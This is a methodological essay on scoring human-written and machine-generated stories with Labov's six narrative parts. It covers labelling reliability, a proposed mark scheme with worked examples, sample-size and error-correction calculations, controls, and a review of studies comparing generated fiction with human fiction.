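Asking a model for the same label again is a poor test of whether the label is right. Chhun and colleagues asked for each rating three times and found the models' ratings very consistent, even though they often differed from people's. The models were also poor at supporting their ratings with evidence from the stories.

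Using different models helps, but they can make the same mistake. In the child's story from the Mandarin study, both people counted the dog coming out to play as part of the first initiating event, and all four models missed it. When the dog later pestered the boy for sausages, three of the four models marked an initiating event that neither person had. A majority vote among the models would have made both wrong answers look certain.

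Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts, in *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines*, studied how well language models grade children's retellings of stories. With a suitable marking scheme the models were nearly as reliable as people, but they did well on the easy cases and poorly on the ambiguous ones. It therefore makes sense for people to label the clauses on which the models disagree. They should also check a random selection of the clauses on which the models agree, to catch mistakes the models share.

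The tester should calculate the model's agreement with human labellers separately for human and generated stories. Mistakes that are equally common in both mainly increase the number of stories the test needs, but mistakes that differ between the two can bias the comparison, as a human reader's habits can.

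## Turning labels into a score, with a worked example

Once every clause has a label, the tester has to turn the labels into a score. The simplest way is to count how many of the six parts the story has. The tester can also check whether the parts come in a sensible order. A pointless story can get full marks on both measures, so the tester can also judge whether each part serves its purpose.

### Presence, order and function

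To score presence, the tester gives a story one point for each part that has at least one clause, for a total of 0 to 6. The weakness is that a sentence such as "It was unforgettable" earns the evaluation point no matter what happened before it.

Some researchers add a point for order. In *The macrostructure of narratives produced by children acquiring Finnish Sign Language*, children earned points for each of five episodes in a story and one more point for telling it in chronological order. This works when everyone tells the same story, because the scorer knows the right order, but an invented story has no original to compare it with.

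Another difficulty is that several of Labov's definitions already include a position. An abstract has to come at the beginning, a coda at the end and a resolution after the most reportable event, so a story that has these parts nearly always has them in the right order. A more useful test is whether a reader can put all the events, including any flashbacks, into one clear sequence. Readers can also note whether they had the background they needed when they reached the central event.

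Judging function takes longer, but some existing scales partly do it. *Reading and Writing Skills in Adolescents With Autism Spectrum Disorder* scored compositions from 0 to 2 for setting, character, conflict and resolution. For conflict, a writer got 1 if a character wanted something and 2 if something also stood in the way. This is stricter than counting parts, but a character with a wish and no obstacle still earns half marks. Language models can easily add a wish to any story, so a test of generated fiction should not give marks for function just because a clause has the right label.

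The tester should report presence, order and function separately, because a single total can hide where a difference lies. For example, in *An Investigation of the Coherence of Oral Narratives*, researchers scored people's stories about their own lives from 0 to 3 on each of context, chronology and theme. Spoken stories averaged 6.93 out of 9 and written ones 5.61, but nearly all of the gap came from context and theme. The difference in chronology was small enough to be due to chance. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, because the spoken stories were about turning points and the written ones were about high and low points in people's lives.

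### What each part should be worth

According to Labov, listeners dismiss a story for two reasons. They may find it unreportable and ask "So what?", or they may find its causes inadequate and treat it as a fabrication. Neither reason involves a missing abstract or coda. A generated story needs these parts even less than a spoken one, because the user's prompt has already introduced the subject and the reader can see where the text stops.

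Peterson and McCabe recorded 1,124 stories from 96 children aged about three and a half to nine and a half, and called abstracts, similar openings and codas "superfluous niceties". The youngest children began with an abstract less than 5% of the time. The two oldest groups did so at least 20% of the time, but many of their stories still lacked one. Only about a sixth of all stories had a formal ending.

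The following marks reflect these priorities. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested them on a large set of stories.

| What the readers judge | Its job | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Sums up the events to come | 1 |
| Orientation | Gives readers the background they need to follow the story | 2 |
| Complicating action: central event | Stands out from the other events and matters to someone | 4 |
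| Complicating action: causes | Explain how the central event came about | 4 |
| Evaluation | Shows why the events are worth telling | 6 |
| Resolution | Shows what came of the central event | 2 |
| Coda | Brings the reader back to the time of telling | 1 |

The maximum score is 20. Readers can give half marks for anything except the abstract and the coda. A story with neither an abstract nor a coda loses only two marks, but one without a central event loses ten, because the causes then have nothing to explain and the resolution has nothing to follow. If it also has no point, it can score at most four.

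The tester should decide how many points each row is worth before reading any stories, then score the stories and recalculate the results with every row worth the same. If one model beats another under only one of these point systems, the tester has not shown that its stories are better.

### High-point analysis

Peterson and McCabe adapted Labov's work to sort each story into one of seven types, rather than adding up marks. The type depended on how the story built up to a high point, or crisis, and what happened afterwards. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (2026) cites this method as one of three approaches to story structure. The other two concern characters' goals and the links between propositions.

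To find the high point, a scorer looks for an event that the teller stops the action to dwell on and that is also the crisis of the story. The second condition is needed because tellers also pause over minor events. The scorer then checks whether earlier events lead up to the high point and later ones resolve it. An orientation at the beginning or a coda at the end does not affect the story's type.

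If the story has no high point, the scorer asks whether the listener can follow the events. A plain list of events is "chronological," and a story that leaves out major events for the listener to guess is "leap-frogging." The table shows how common each type was at each age, based on each child's three longest stories.

| Type | Pattern | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 | Age 8 | Age 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
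| Classic | Builds to a high point, dwells on it and resolves it | 12% | 21% | 35% | 48% | 62% | 58% |
| Ending at the high point | Builds to a high point and stops | 2% | 29% | 23% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Leap-frogging | Jumps between events and omits major ones | 29% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chronological | Lists events one after another | 23% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 21% | 13% |
| Impoverished | Has too few events, or keeps returning to the same two | 15% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
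| Disoriented | Is too confused to understand | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Miscellaneous | Fits no other type | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 6% |

Four-year-olds often left out events that the listener needed to know about. Five-year-olds were more likely to stop at the crisis, and from the age of six the classic type was the most common. Even at eight, about a fifth of the stories were chronological, so children who could speak fluently and keep events in order still sometimes told a story without a high point.

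Peterson and McCabe classified the 288 stories separately and agreed on 87% of them. Calculating chance agreement from how common each type was overall gives a kappa of about 0.83, much higher than the figures for labelling single clauses. But they had invented most of the types themselves, so other readers might agree less.

Even Peterson and McCabe were inconsistent about one story. An eight-year-old girl told them that she had run outside with a message for her grandmother, stepped on a bee, and gone back in to have something put on the sting. They classified this story as classic in one chapter and chronological in another. It has a clear event and an outcome, but almost nothing shows that the sting mattered to her. Another girl, aged five, said that she stepped on a bee and screamed and cried until her neighbour, father and brother came out and carried her into the house. They consistently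 classified that story as classic. They argued that without evaluation, any classic story could have been just a list of events.

They also asked seven adults to rate all the stories from 1 to 6 without telling them what to look for. Eleven of the 15 highest-rated stories were classic, compared with one of the 16 lowest-rated. Six of the lowest-rated were chronological. Exciting subjects did not explain the ratings, since seven of the best stories and six of the worst were about what the researchers called "blood-and-guts" experiences. But 14 of the 15 best stories came from children in the three oldest groups, so the adults may have been responding partly to better vocabulary and clearer speech.

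High-point analysis works less well for stories with more than one crisis. One boy told how he surprised everyone by hitting the ball in a baseball game, and the ball hit his cousin in the head. Peterson and McCabe admitted that treating the injury as the only high point was rather arbitrary. They classed another child's account of the deaths of several cats as miscellaneous because each death had its own crisis. They advised later researchers to allow several high points, which is good advice for fiction too.

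The types also don't rank stories from bad to good. A ghost story may stop at its high point on purpose, although Peterson and McCabe thought that children who did this had usually just stopped too soon. A tester can therefore report the share of a model's stories in each type, but shouldn't automatically mark a story down because it isn't classic.

### Ruth's library book

The story in this table is made up for illustration. It has 14 clauses and something for each of Labov's six labels.

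| Clause | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a | This is about the day Ruth took a library book back. | Abstract |
| b | It was a grey Thursday in March. | Orientation |
| c | Ruth lived alone above the bakery. | Orientation |
| d | She found the book under a cushion. | Complicating action |
| e | She put on her blue coat | Complicating action |
| f | and walked to Mill Street. | Complicating action |
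| g | The librarian was sorting magazines. | Orientation |
| h | Ruth gave her the book. | Complicating action |
| i | It was a moment that would stay with Ruth forever. | Evaluation |
| j | The librarian scanned the book | Resolution |
| k | and gave Ruth a receipt. | Resolution |
| l | Ruth walked home | Resolution |
| m | and made soup. | Resolution |
| n | She still uses that library every week. | Coda |

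"Ruth took a library book back" stays with the main clause in (a) because it depends on that clause. Eight clauses report events, and swapping any neighbouring two would change the order in which things happened, so the story has plenty of temporal junctures. It scores 6 out of 6 for presence, and a reader can easily put its events in order.

However, the presence score depends on requiring the labeller to choose a central event, which is generous to the story. The labeller will probably choose (h), because it is announced in the abstract and described as unforgettable in the next clause. Everything after (h), including the walk home and the soup, then counts as resolution. If the labeller may answer that no event stands out, (j) to (m) become complicating action, so the story has no resolution and scores 5.

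The story does much worse on function. It earns 1 mark for the abstract, 2 for the orientation and 1 for the coda, since the reader can follow who Ruth is and what she does. The central event gets no marks because returning a book is as common as walking to the library, and it changes nothing for Ruth or the librarian. The causes and resolution also get none. The narrator insists in clause (i) that the moment mattered but gives no reason, so evaluation gets 0. The total is 4 out of 20.

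In high-point analysis the story is chronological. Peterson and McCabe's rule about pauses prevents a scorer from calling it classic just because it pauses at (i) and then continues.

### The story revised

The revision has to give Ruth a reason to care whether the book comes back, which adding adjectives to (i) would not do. This version has 13 clauses and no abstract.

| Clause | Text | Label |
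|---|---|---|
| a | It was a Thursday in March. | Orientation |
| b | Ruth had told the whole building that the boy who cleaned for her had stolen her library book. | Orientation |
| c | She found the book under a cushion. | Complicating action |
| d | She could have pushed it back. | Evaluation |
| e | She put on her coat | Complicating action |
| f | and walked to Mill Street. | Complicating action |
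| g | The boy's mother was working at the desk. | Orientation |
| h | Ruth didn't use the box by the door. | Evaluation |
| i | She put the book in the woman's hands. | Complicating action |
| j | The woman read the title. | Resolution |
| k | "He told you he hadn't," she said. | Resolution, with evaluation |
| l | Ruth went home. | Resolution |
| m | She does her own cleaning now. | Coda |

Ruth still finds a book, walks to the library and hands it over, but this is now a confession to the mother of a boy she has wrongly accused. It is a confession because of the accusation in (b), and the discovery in (c) makes it possible. Ruth's reason for not hiding the book again is unstated, though most readers will suppose that she is ashamed.

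| What the readers judge | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Orientation | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Central event | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Causes | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Evaluation | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Resolution | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Coda | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **Function total** | **4 of 20** | **18 of 20** |
| **Parts present** | **6 of 6** | **5 of 6** |
| **High-point type** | **Chronological** | **Classic** |

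Each of the two evaluation clauses mentions something Ruth could have done to avoid confessing, and one comes just before the confession. They show how hard confessing is for her without naming a feeling. The resolution gets half marks because the reader never learns whether Ruth told the neighbours the truth. The revised version would still score higher than the first, 5.5 out of 7 against 3, if evaluation and the central event counted no more than the other rows.

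These marks only illustrate the method, because someone who writes a story to make a point will find the point in it. In a real test, two readers who have not seen the prompt would score each version separately. It would also help to give each reader only one version, since the revised story makes the first look even emptier.

### How many stories a comparison needs

Suppose that 40% of a model's stories have an effective resolution, compared with 60% of people's stories. A tester usually wants enough stories to detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time, which is called 80% power. At the usual 5% significance level, the tester would wrongly find a difference about one time in twenty if there were none.

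If the two true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of stories needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With shares of 0.40 and 0.60, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94.1, so the tester needs about 95 stories from people and 95 from the model.

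This assumes perfect labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula for an imperfect labeller:

reported share = (true share × share of real cases found) + (share without the part × false-alarm rate)

A labeller who is right 80% of the time, both when the part is there and when it isn't, will report it in 44% of the model's stories (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60) and 56% of the human stories. These errors reduce the gap from 20 points to 12, so the tester needs about 270 stories per group to detect it.

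| Labeller's accuracy | Reported shares | Visible gap | Stories per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% and 60% | 20 points | About 95 |
| 90% | 42% and 58% | 16 points | About 150 |
| 80% | 44% and 56% | 12 points | About 270 |
| 70% | 46% and 54% | 8 points | About 610 |

Raw shares can be badly wrong even for one group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. A labeller with the same error rates would report codas in 30% of stories even if none had one.

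The tester can correct the shares with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (share of real cases found − false-alarm rate)

For the model's stories, this gives (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 40%. The correction doesn't reduce the number of stories needed, because dividing by 0.60 enlarges the random error along with the gap. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected figure grows with one over the square of that divisor. Here, that multiplies the variance by about 2.8, roughly the same factor as the increase from 95 stories to 270.

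The tester also has to estimate the labeller's accuracy from stories that people have checked. If the labeller finds the part in 16 of 20 stories that have it, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A correction based on this estimate may therefore be much less precise than it looks.

Correction can widen a false gap between the groups if the labeller is less accurate on one of them. Suppose half the stories in each group have a coda, and the labeller finds 80% of them. Its false-alarm rate is 20% on human stories but 40% on generated ones, perhaps because the model often ends on a thoughtful sentence. The labeller will report codas in 50% of the human stories and 60% of the generated ones. If the tester uses the human error rates to correct both, the generated share rises to about 67%, and the false gap grows from 10 points to 17. *Bias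 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns about sharing a correction this way, which is another reason to measure the labeller's accuracy separately for each group.

These calculations treat every story as independent. Ninety-five answers to one prompt may share a plot, so it is better to spread the stories over many prompts. The tester should also choose the main comparison in advance. If there are no real differences, testing all six parts at the 5% level gives about a 26% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent.

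### Controls

Before trusting a score, the tester should check that damaging a story, for example by shuffling its sentences, lowers its score. *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives* (2025) describes a shuffle test in which a language model calculates how likely the original and shuffled texts are. A lower likelihood suggests that a text is less coherent. To check a Labovian score, the tester can give the shuffled stories to the same readers or model that will score the real ones.

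It is best to shuffle only the clauses that report events, and to replace pronouns with names where necessary. Otherwise the scorer may respond to an unclear "she" instead of the order of events. In Ruth's revised story, moving (i) before (c) makes her hand over a book she hasn't found yet, so the marks for causes should fall sharply. If they don't, the scorer is probably responding to the story's subject or the quality of its sentences.

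The second control removes the evaluation but keeps the events. For Ruth's story, this means deleting (d) and (h) and replacing the mother's remark with "Thank you". The marks for evaluation should fall, though perhaps not to zero, because readers still know about the false accusation. The score for the order of events should stay the same.

A stripped story is also shorter, and the scorer might mark it down for that reason alone. The tester should therefore make another version by cutting the same number of words from clauses without evaluation. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* used a similar control when it compared disabling a model's narrative features with disabling random ones. The readers didn't know which story was which, and the one written without the narrative features appeared first in 45 of the 90 pairs. The researchers also repaired damaged punctuation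 by the same rules in both sets, so that it wouldn't reveal which features had been disabled.

If a language model does the scoring, the tester should check that small changes to the prompt don't change the result. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* asked models to rate coherence from 1 to 7, using three wordings, each in ten layouts. A scorer that separates damaged stories from intact ones under only a few of those thirty prompts would be a poor choice.

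### Stories written to a template

The third control is a set of stories whose prompt names all six parts. A model can satisfy such a prompt with a sentence or two for each part, and Ruth's first story shows that even a phrase or a word can be enough. "This is about the day" supplies an abstract, "a moment that would stay with Ruth forever" an evaluation, and "still" in the last line a coda. The story gets full marks for presence and probably for order.

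The tester should give the same model the same subjects with and without the template. If the presence scores rise with the template but the function scores stay the same, the count of parts is measuring how well the model follows instructions.

Some checks are harder to pass just by filling in headings. For example, readers can delete an earlier clause and see whether the central event still makes sense. Without the accusation, Ruth's confession is just the return of a book, and the mother's reply is baffling. In the first version, readers can delete the cushion, the coat and the magazines, and the central event makes just as much sense.

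Another check is to extract the evaluation clauses from ten stories, replace the names with "someone", and ask readers to match each set to its story. Random guessing would match one set correctly on average. "It was a moment that would stay with someone forever" could belong to any of the ten, but "Someone didn't use the box by the door" fits only a few plots. A specific clause can still be pointless, so readers should also explain why it matters.

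A more demanding template could ask for a rare event, a chain of causes and a choice that the character nearly made. A model might write a much better story in response, and it should get the marks if it does. But the prompt would have supplied part of the plan, so human writers in the comparison should get the same instructions.

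## What studies of generated stories have found

Nobody seems to have published a study that labels a large sample of generated stories, clause by clause, with all six of Labov's parts. Watahiki and colleagues used the full scheme in 2026, but on interviews with people. Studies comparing generated stories with human ones have measured other things, such as how openly a narrator states the theme or how early the climax comes. Some of these measures are close to one of Labov's parts and others barely relate to any of them, so any conclusion about the parts is an inference.

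### Explained themes and single plots

*StoryScope*, the largest comparison, covers 61,608 stories, made up of 10,272 human stories and their counterparts from five models. The stories average 4,753 words, about nineteen times the 250 words that would suit an everyday story in Labov's sense. The human stories came from published anthologies, so editors had presumably rejected many weaker ones.

The researchers wanted to know whether the writers differed in how they built a story, apart from how they worded it. They had GPT-5.1 reduce 600 stories to outlines, compare the versions written for the same prompt, and propose questions whose answers would distinguish the writers. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the resulting 304 questions, which had fixed answers, for every story. In a check of 240 answers, its agreement with people had a mean kappa of 0.84.

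A classifier then used the answers to separate human stories from generated ones. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% with 257 questions about narrative and none about style, and 84.8% with only 30 of those questions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two groups, so a classifier can't do well just by labeling every story as generated.

Programs that read the raw text did better, at up to 99.9%, so detecting generated fiction doesn't require analyzing plots. But the narrative result shows that generated stories differ from human ones in more than wording. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overblown prose, the narrative classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

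The table gives some of the differences and the part of Labov's model that each comes nearest to.

| What the researchers measured | Human stories | Generated stories | Nearest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% | External evaluation |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% | Evaluation in quoted speech |
| Bodily sensations or metaphors convey emotion | 38% | 81% | Embedded evaluation |
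| The story names emotions outright | 29% | 8% | Evaluation |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% | Complicating action |
| The main character's choices bring about the ending | 46% | 69% | Resolution |
| The ending is an inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% | Resolution |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% | Abstract, external evaluation or coda |

The closest match is between explaining the theme and Labov's external evaluation, but a theme is a general idea, such as the harm pride does, while evaluation shows why particular events mattered to someone. A story that explains its theme can also have plenty of embedded evaluation, which a yes-or-no question about the narrator's comments would miss. More than half of the human stories also explained their themes, so an explained theme is weak evidence that a model wrote a story.

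The figures on emotion are harder to interpret. Generated stories rarely state that a character is afraid. In an example from *StoryScope*, fear appears as a tightening chest, a cold sweat and dimming lamplight. Labov counted inner sensations as subjective, along with emotions. A tightening chest is therefore no more objective in his sense than "she was afraid", because nobody else in the room could see it.

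Generated stories also had tighter causal chains and fewer flashbacks and jumps in time. Labov's speakers told their stories in order too, and his account of how a story is built depends on causes. Generated stories might therefore score higher than published human fiction on the order of events and the causes of the central event.

The five models also differed from one another. Events in Claude's stories escalated less than in any other group, including the human one. Escalation is only loosely related to the most reportable event, which has to stand out from the rest but doesn't need a steady rise in tension before it. Harold Shambaugh's story goes from an argument to a cut throat with almost nothing in between. Claude's stories also often ended with epilogues. An epilogue is a coda only if it returns to the time of telling. Otherwise it is part of the resolution. GPT often framed a story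 as someone looking back over years or decades, which at least gives the narrator a time of telling to return to.

The 304 questions somewhat exaggerate the contrast because the researchers chose them for how well they separated the writers. The human writers were also free from the prompts, which may explain some of their subplots and flashbacks.

### How the stories end

A second comparison, *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), looked at main characters and found a similar tendency toward settled endings. It used 200 human stories from a Reddit forum, 50 in each of four genres. Llama-70B inferred a prompt from each story, and eight models wrote 4,400 stories from those prompts. A classifier then placed each main character on eight scales, such as simple or complex and static or changing.

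On seven of the eight scales, most characters in human-written stories fell on the same side as most characters in generated ones. The exception was closure. Most generated stories settled the main character's fate and left no questions about that character, while most human-written stories left something open. Brei and colleagues think models "play it safe" by resolving open questions.

Closure in this sense requires much more than Labov's resolution, which can leave the problem unsolved. Brei and colleagues would have to call the end of Shambaugh's story open, although Labov counted it as resolution. Their result therefore doesn't show that generated stories have more resolution than human ones, or that human stories with open endings lack it.

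The labels are also uncertain, despite the size of the collection. Two experts who labelled 100 stories agreed with a kappa of 0.56 across all eight scales, and the researchers say their classifier labels stories less well than people do. Only 3% of prompts led to the same closure label in every story written from them, so a tester who wants to know how a model usually ends its stories needs several stories per prompt.

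Generated main characters were also more likely to change during the story. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) found that order and tradition prevail in story after story. The two results are compatible if the character changes and the world around them doesn't. In the most common American plot in that study, a woman comes home from a stressful life in the city, finds her town in trouble and organises a community event. The town goes back to what it was, and she changes her mind and decides to stay.

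### The same story many times

Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o-mini for 50 stories of 1,500 words for each of 236 countries, with prompts that requested, for example, a "potential" American story. The stories for nearly every country had the same plot, in which someone in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving local traditions. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the main character organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. The Norwegian stories include fjords and forest spirits, but their villages recover in much the same way. Some characters in the Indian stories want to leave home for an education, though many of them come back.

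Most of Labov's parts would be easy to find in these stories, which have places, people, a problem and a result. It is less clear that they have a most reportable event, because a festival is a mild subject for a 1,500-word story. Labov would add that reportability depends on the occasion, and a festival could be a great event in a village that had lost one. But Rettberg and Wigers also found that the stories played down tension and sanitized real conflicts, so little is at risk if the festival fails.

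Rettberg and Wigers's study has no human stories written from the same prompt, and people asked for a "potential Norwegian story" might also write about fjords. They mention that Hallmark films were already very alike before people used chatbots. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) describes a more systematic way to look for a shared template. A program hides the names and other cultural markers in each story, then measures how much of the remaining wording matches. This would detect sentences that differ only in whether they mention olive trees or fjords, but it could miss two stories that tell the same plot in different words.

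Other researchers have asked whether different models converge on the same stories. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* reanalysed 51,240 of the generated stories in *StoryScope*, using 213 of its questions. The measure compares the average distance between two models' stories when the prompt is the same (*D*same) with the distance when the prompts are different but similar (*D*matched):

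convergence = (*D*matched − *D*same) / *D*matched

Stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories from different prompts (a score of 0.409, where 0 would mean that sharing a prompt made no difference). The score fell to 0.250 when the comparison used only the 690 prompts that had a very similar neighbour. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from what the prompts asked for, although these 690 prompts may also differ from the rest in other ways.

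That analysis left out the human stories, so it can't show whether people given the same prompt would converge just as much. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) could test this in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* because they used a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt. They took 44 prompts with two popular human stories each, all between 200 and 300 words. The writers of each pair had posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made copying less likely. Ten models also wrote two stories for each prompt.

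The researchers showed readers one story and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. In 11 of the sets, the first story was by a person, and readers chose between another person's story and a model's. They chose the model's story 73% of the time. Eleven sets are very few, but an automatic method produced a similar result on a much larger number. The method compared summaries of each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and it agreed with the readers' choices 82% of the time. In the larger group of sets, it matched the first human story with the other human story only 31% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

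Stories that two people write from the same prompt tend to differ more from each other than from a model's version. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like an average of what people would write. When a model wrote the first story, the automatic method matched it with a human story only 9% to 17% of the time.

Asking for variety didn't help much. The researchers gave the models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the new stories were still more similar to other generated stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, had a clear effect on only one of three small models.

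None of this relates directly to Labov's six parts, because he compared events within a story. Ten stories about ten village festivals could each have a clear central event, a full causal chain and good evaluation, and score 18 out of 20, so a six-part score can't detect this kind of sameness across stories. But readers who have checked each story will already have written its central event in one sentence, so the tester can count the different events.

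### Where the crisis comes

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared the timing of turning points in synopses written by people and by GPT-4. They took 819 film synopses from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a new one from each film's genre, opening situation and reworded title. Trained readers marked five turning points in 440 of the synopses. GPT-4 placed the early turning points about where people did, but it placed the major setback and climax too early.

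The climax is roughly Labov's most reportable event, although Tian and colleagues' definition also includes the solution of the main conflict. Labov doesn't say how far into a story the central event should come, but an early climax leaves less room to explain how the event came about and to make the listener wait for it. Synopses are poor evidence of that waiting because film summaries leave out most of the evaluation.

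GPT-4 also wrote fewer unhappy stories than people did. Fortunes fell steadily from good to bad in 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's synopses followed the same pattern, in which someone gets into trouble and finds a way out. One reader complained that the characters make a plan and "everything goes according to plan". In Labov's terms, a writer who never puts the plan in danger loses one of the main ways to show that the outcome matters, which is to compare it with what could have happened instead.

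Tian and colleagues then tried to improve the stories by giving GPT-4 more structure. In one version, it wrote an outline and expanded it. In another, the outline also had to mark a point of no return, a major setback and a climax. In a third, people wrote the setback and the climax. Readers ranked the three versions without knowing which was which.

| Version | Most suspenseful | Least suspenseful | Liked most | Liked least |
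|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline only | 7.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4 plans its own turning points | 48.3% | 9.0% | 43.8% | 19.1% |
| People write the setback and climax | 46.1% | 11.2% | 44.9% | 22.5% |

Planning the turning points made a large difference, but who invented them hardly mattered. The events people invented were often more gripping but sometimes made the plot illogical, because GPT-4 had not prepared for them. Labov's account of causes would predict this, since adding a more reportable event to a finished outline supplies the event without its explanation.

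The experiment also shows how much a score can depend on the prompt. A model that does badly when asked for "a story" may do much better when the prompt includes a few sentences about setbacks, so a low score describes what the model writes by default rather than the limit of what it can write. GPT-4 still had trouble with some instructions, producing the requested pattern of rises and falls only 54% of the time.

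### Models that pretend to remember

The evidence closest to Labov's own material comes from models playing people who talk about their lives. In *Narrative coherence in neural language models*, Acciai, Guerrisi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 2,010 such stories. The models had to write as someone aged 3 to 52 telling a therapist about an important event from the past four months.

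The researchers scored each story's context, chronology and theme from 0 to 3, on a scale that draws partly on Labov's 1972 work. Psychologists scored 192 practice stories, and a version of GPT-3.5 trained on their scores rated the rest. The human averages come from an earlier study by Reese and colleagues.

| | Context | Chronology | Theme | Total (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
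| GPT-4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| People | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Context is close to orientation, since stories score higher on it when their time and place are clear. Chronology measures whether a listener could put the events on a timeline, much like the reversal check. Theme combines evaluation with resolution and part of the coda, since a high score requires the teller to develop the topic and its emotional meaning, and to resolve it or connect it with the rest of their life.

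Both models did better than people on context and theme but worse on chronology. This seems at odds with *StoryScope*, in which generated fiction kept to a straighter timeline than human fiction did. One of the printed GPT-4 stories suggests an explanation. In it, James, aged 52, tells the therapist about an old college friend. The clearest event is an email: James says "I received an email from him", with the news that the friend is seriously ill. James then names one feeling after another and says that the experience has taught him to value his relationships. The story has hardly any other events to put in order, and its lesson would fit almost any story about an illness. A labeller using Labov's parts would find much external evaluation and very little complicating action.

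The other printed story is by "Emma", who has just turned four. She wakes up to pancakes, goes to the park, has a picnic, comes home, blows out the candles on her cake and gets a teddy bear. She tells every event in order, skips none, and even announces "the best part" just before the cake. Peterson and McCabe found that real four-year-olds often skip events that the listener needs.

GPT-4's scores averaged 6.3 when it played children and 5.5 when it played a 52-year-old, whereas people's stories become more coherent as they grow up. The human average includes young children, so the models' higher total may partly reflect how badly they imitated a child, and it isn't good evidence that they tell a life story better than an adult does.

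### Which models the researchers tested

All of these results belong to particular models, and newer ones have since replaced the commercial models among them.

| Study | Models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *StoryScope* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | Published short stories |
| Thennal D K and Hatzel | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and six smaller open models | Popular Reddit stories |
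| Brei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and seven models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families | Reddit stories |
| Rettberg and Wigers | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Acciai and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Scores from an earlier study |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4, in a version from 2023 | Film synopses |

The study of convergence between models appeared in November 2026, but it reuses the stories from *StoryScope*, so its date doesn't show how recent the models are. None of the percentages should be applied to a model from autumn 2026 until someone has collected new stories from it.

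Some findings suggest that these habits might last. Brei and colleagues found that larger models created almost the same kinds of characters as smaller ones. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that the strongest models came closer to individual human stories without becoming more varied. *StoryScope* predicts that differences in plot will outlast differences in style, because changing a plot takes more than light editing. That is a reasonable guess, but developers can also train a model to plan its stories differently, and Tian and colleagues' results suggest that this could change the stories a good deal.

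### What readers prefer

If Labov was right about what listeners want, readers should prefer stories with a clear point. In August 2026, news outlets reported a study in *Judgment and Decision Making* in which readers struggled to tell ChatGPT's stories from human ones and often rated ChatGPT's higher (Mehrotra, 2026, *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*). According to Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, more than 2,500 people took part, and they found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing.

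Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story also affected their ratings. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,682 participants, which may be one part of the larger study. ChatGPT's advantage was greatest when readers wrongly thought a person had written its stories. Readers gave a story lower ratings when they believed an AI had written it.

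A German experiment had found the opposite on absorption. For *I, ChatGPT* (2025), Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 100 students at a German university 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words on a given subject, such as a creative saleswoman. In September 2023, they gave the same 100 subjects to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Each of 380 readers then read one story and answered questions about it on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers did not mention AI to the readers until the end.

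| | Students' stories | ChatGPT's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |
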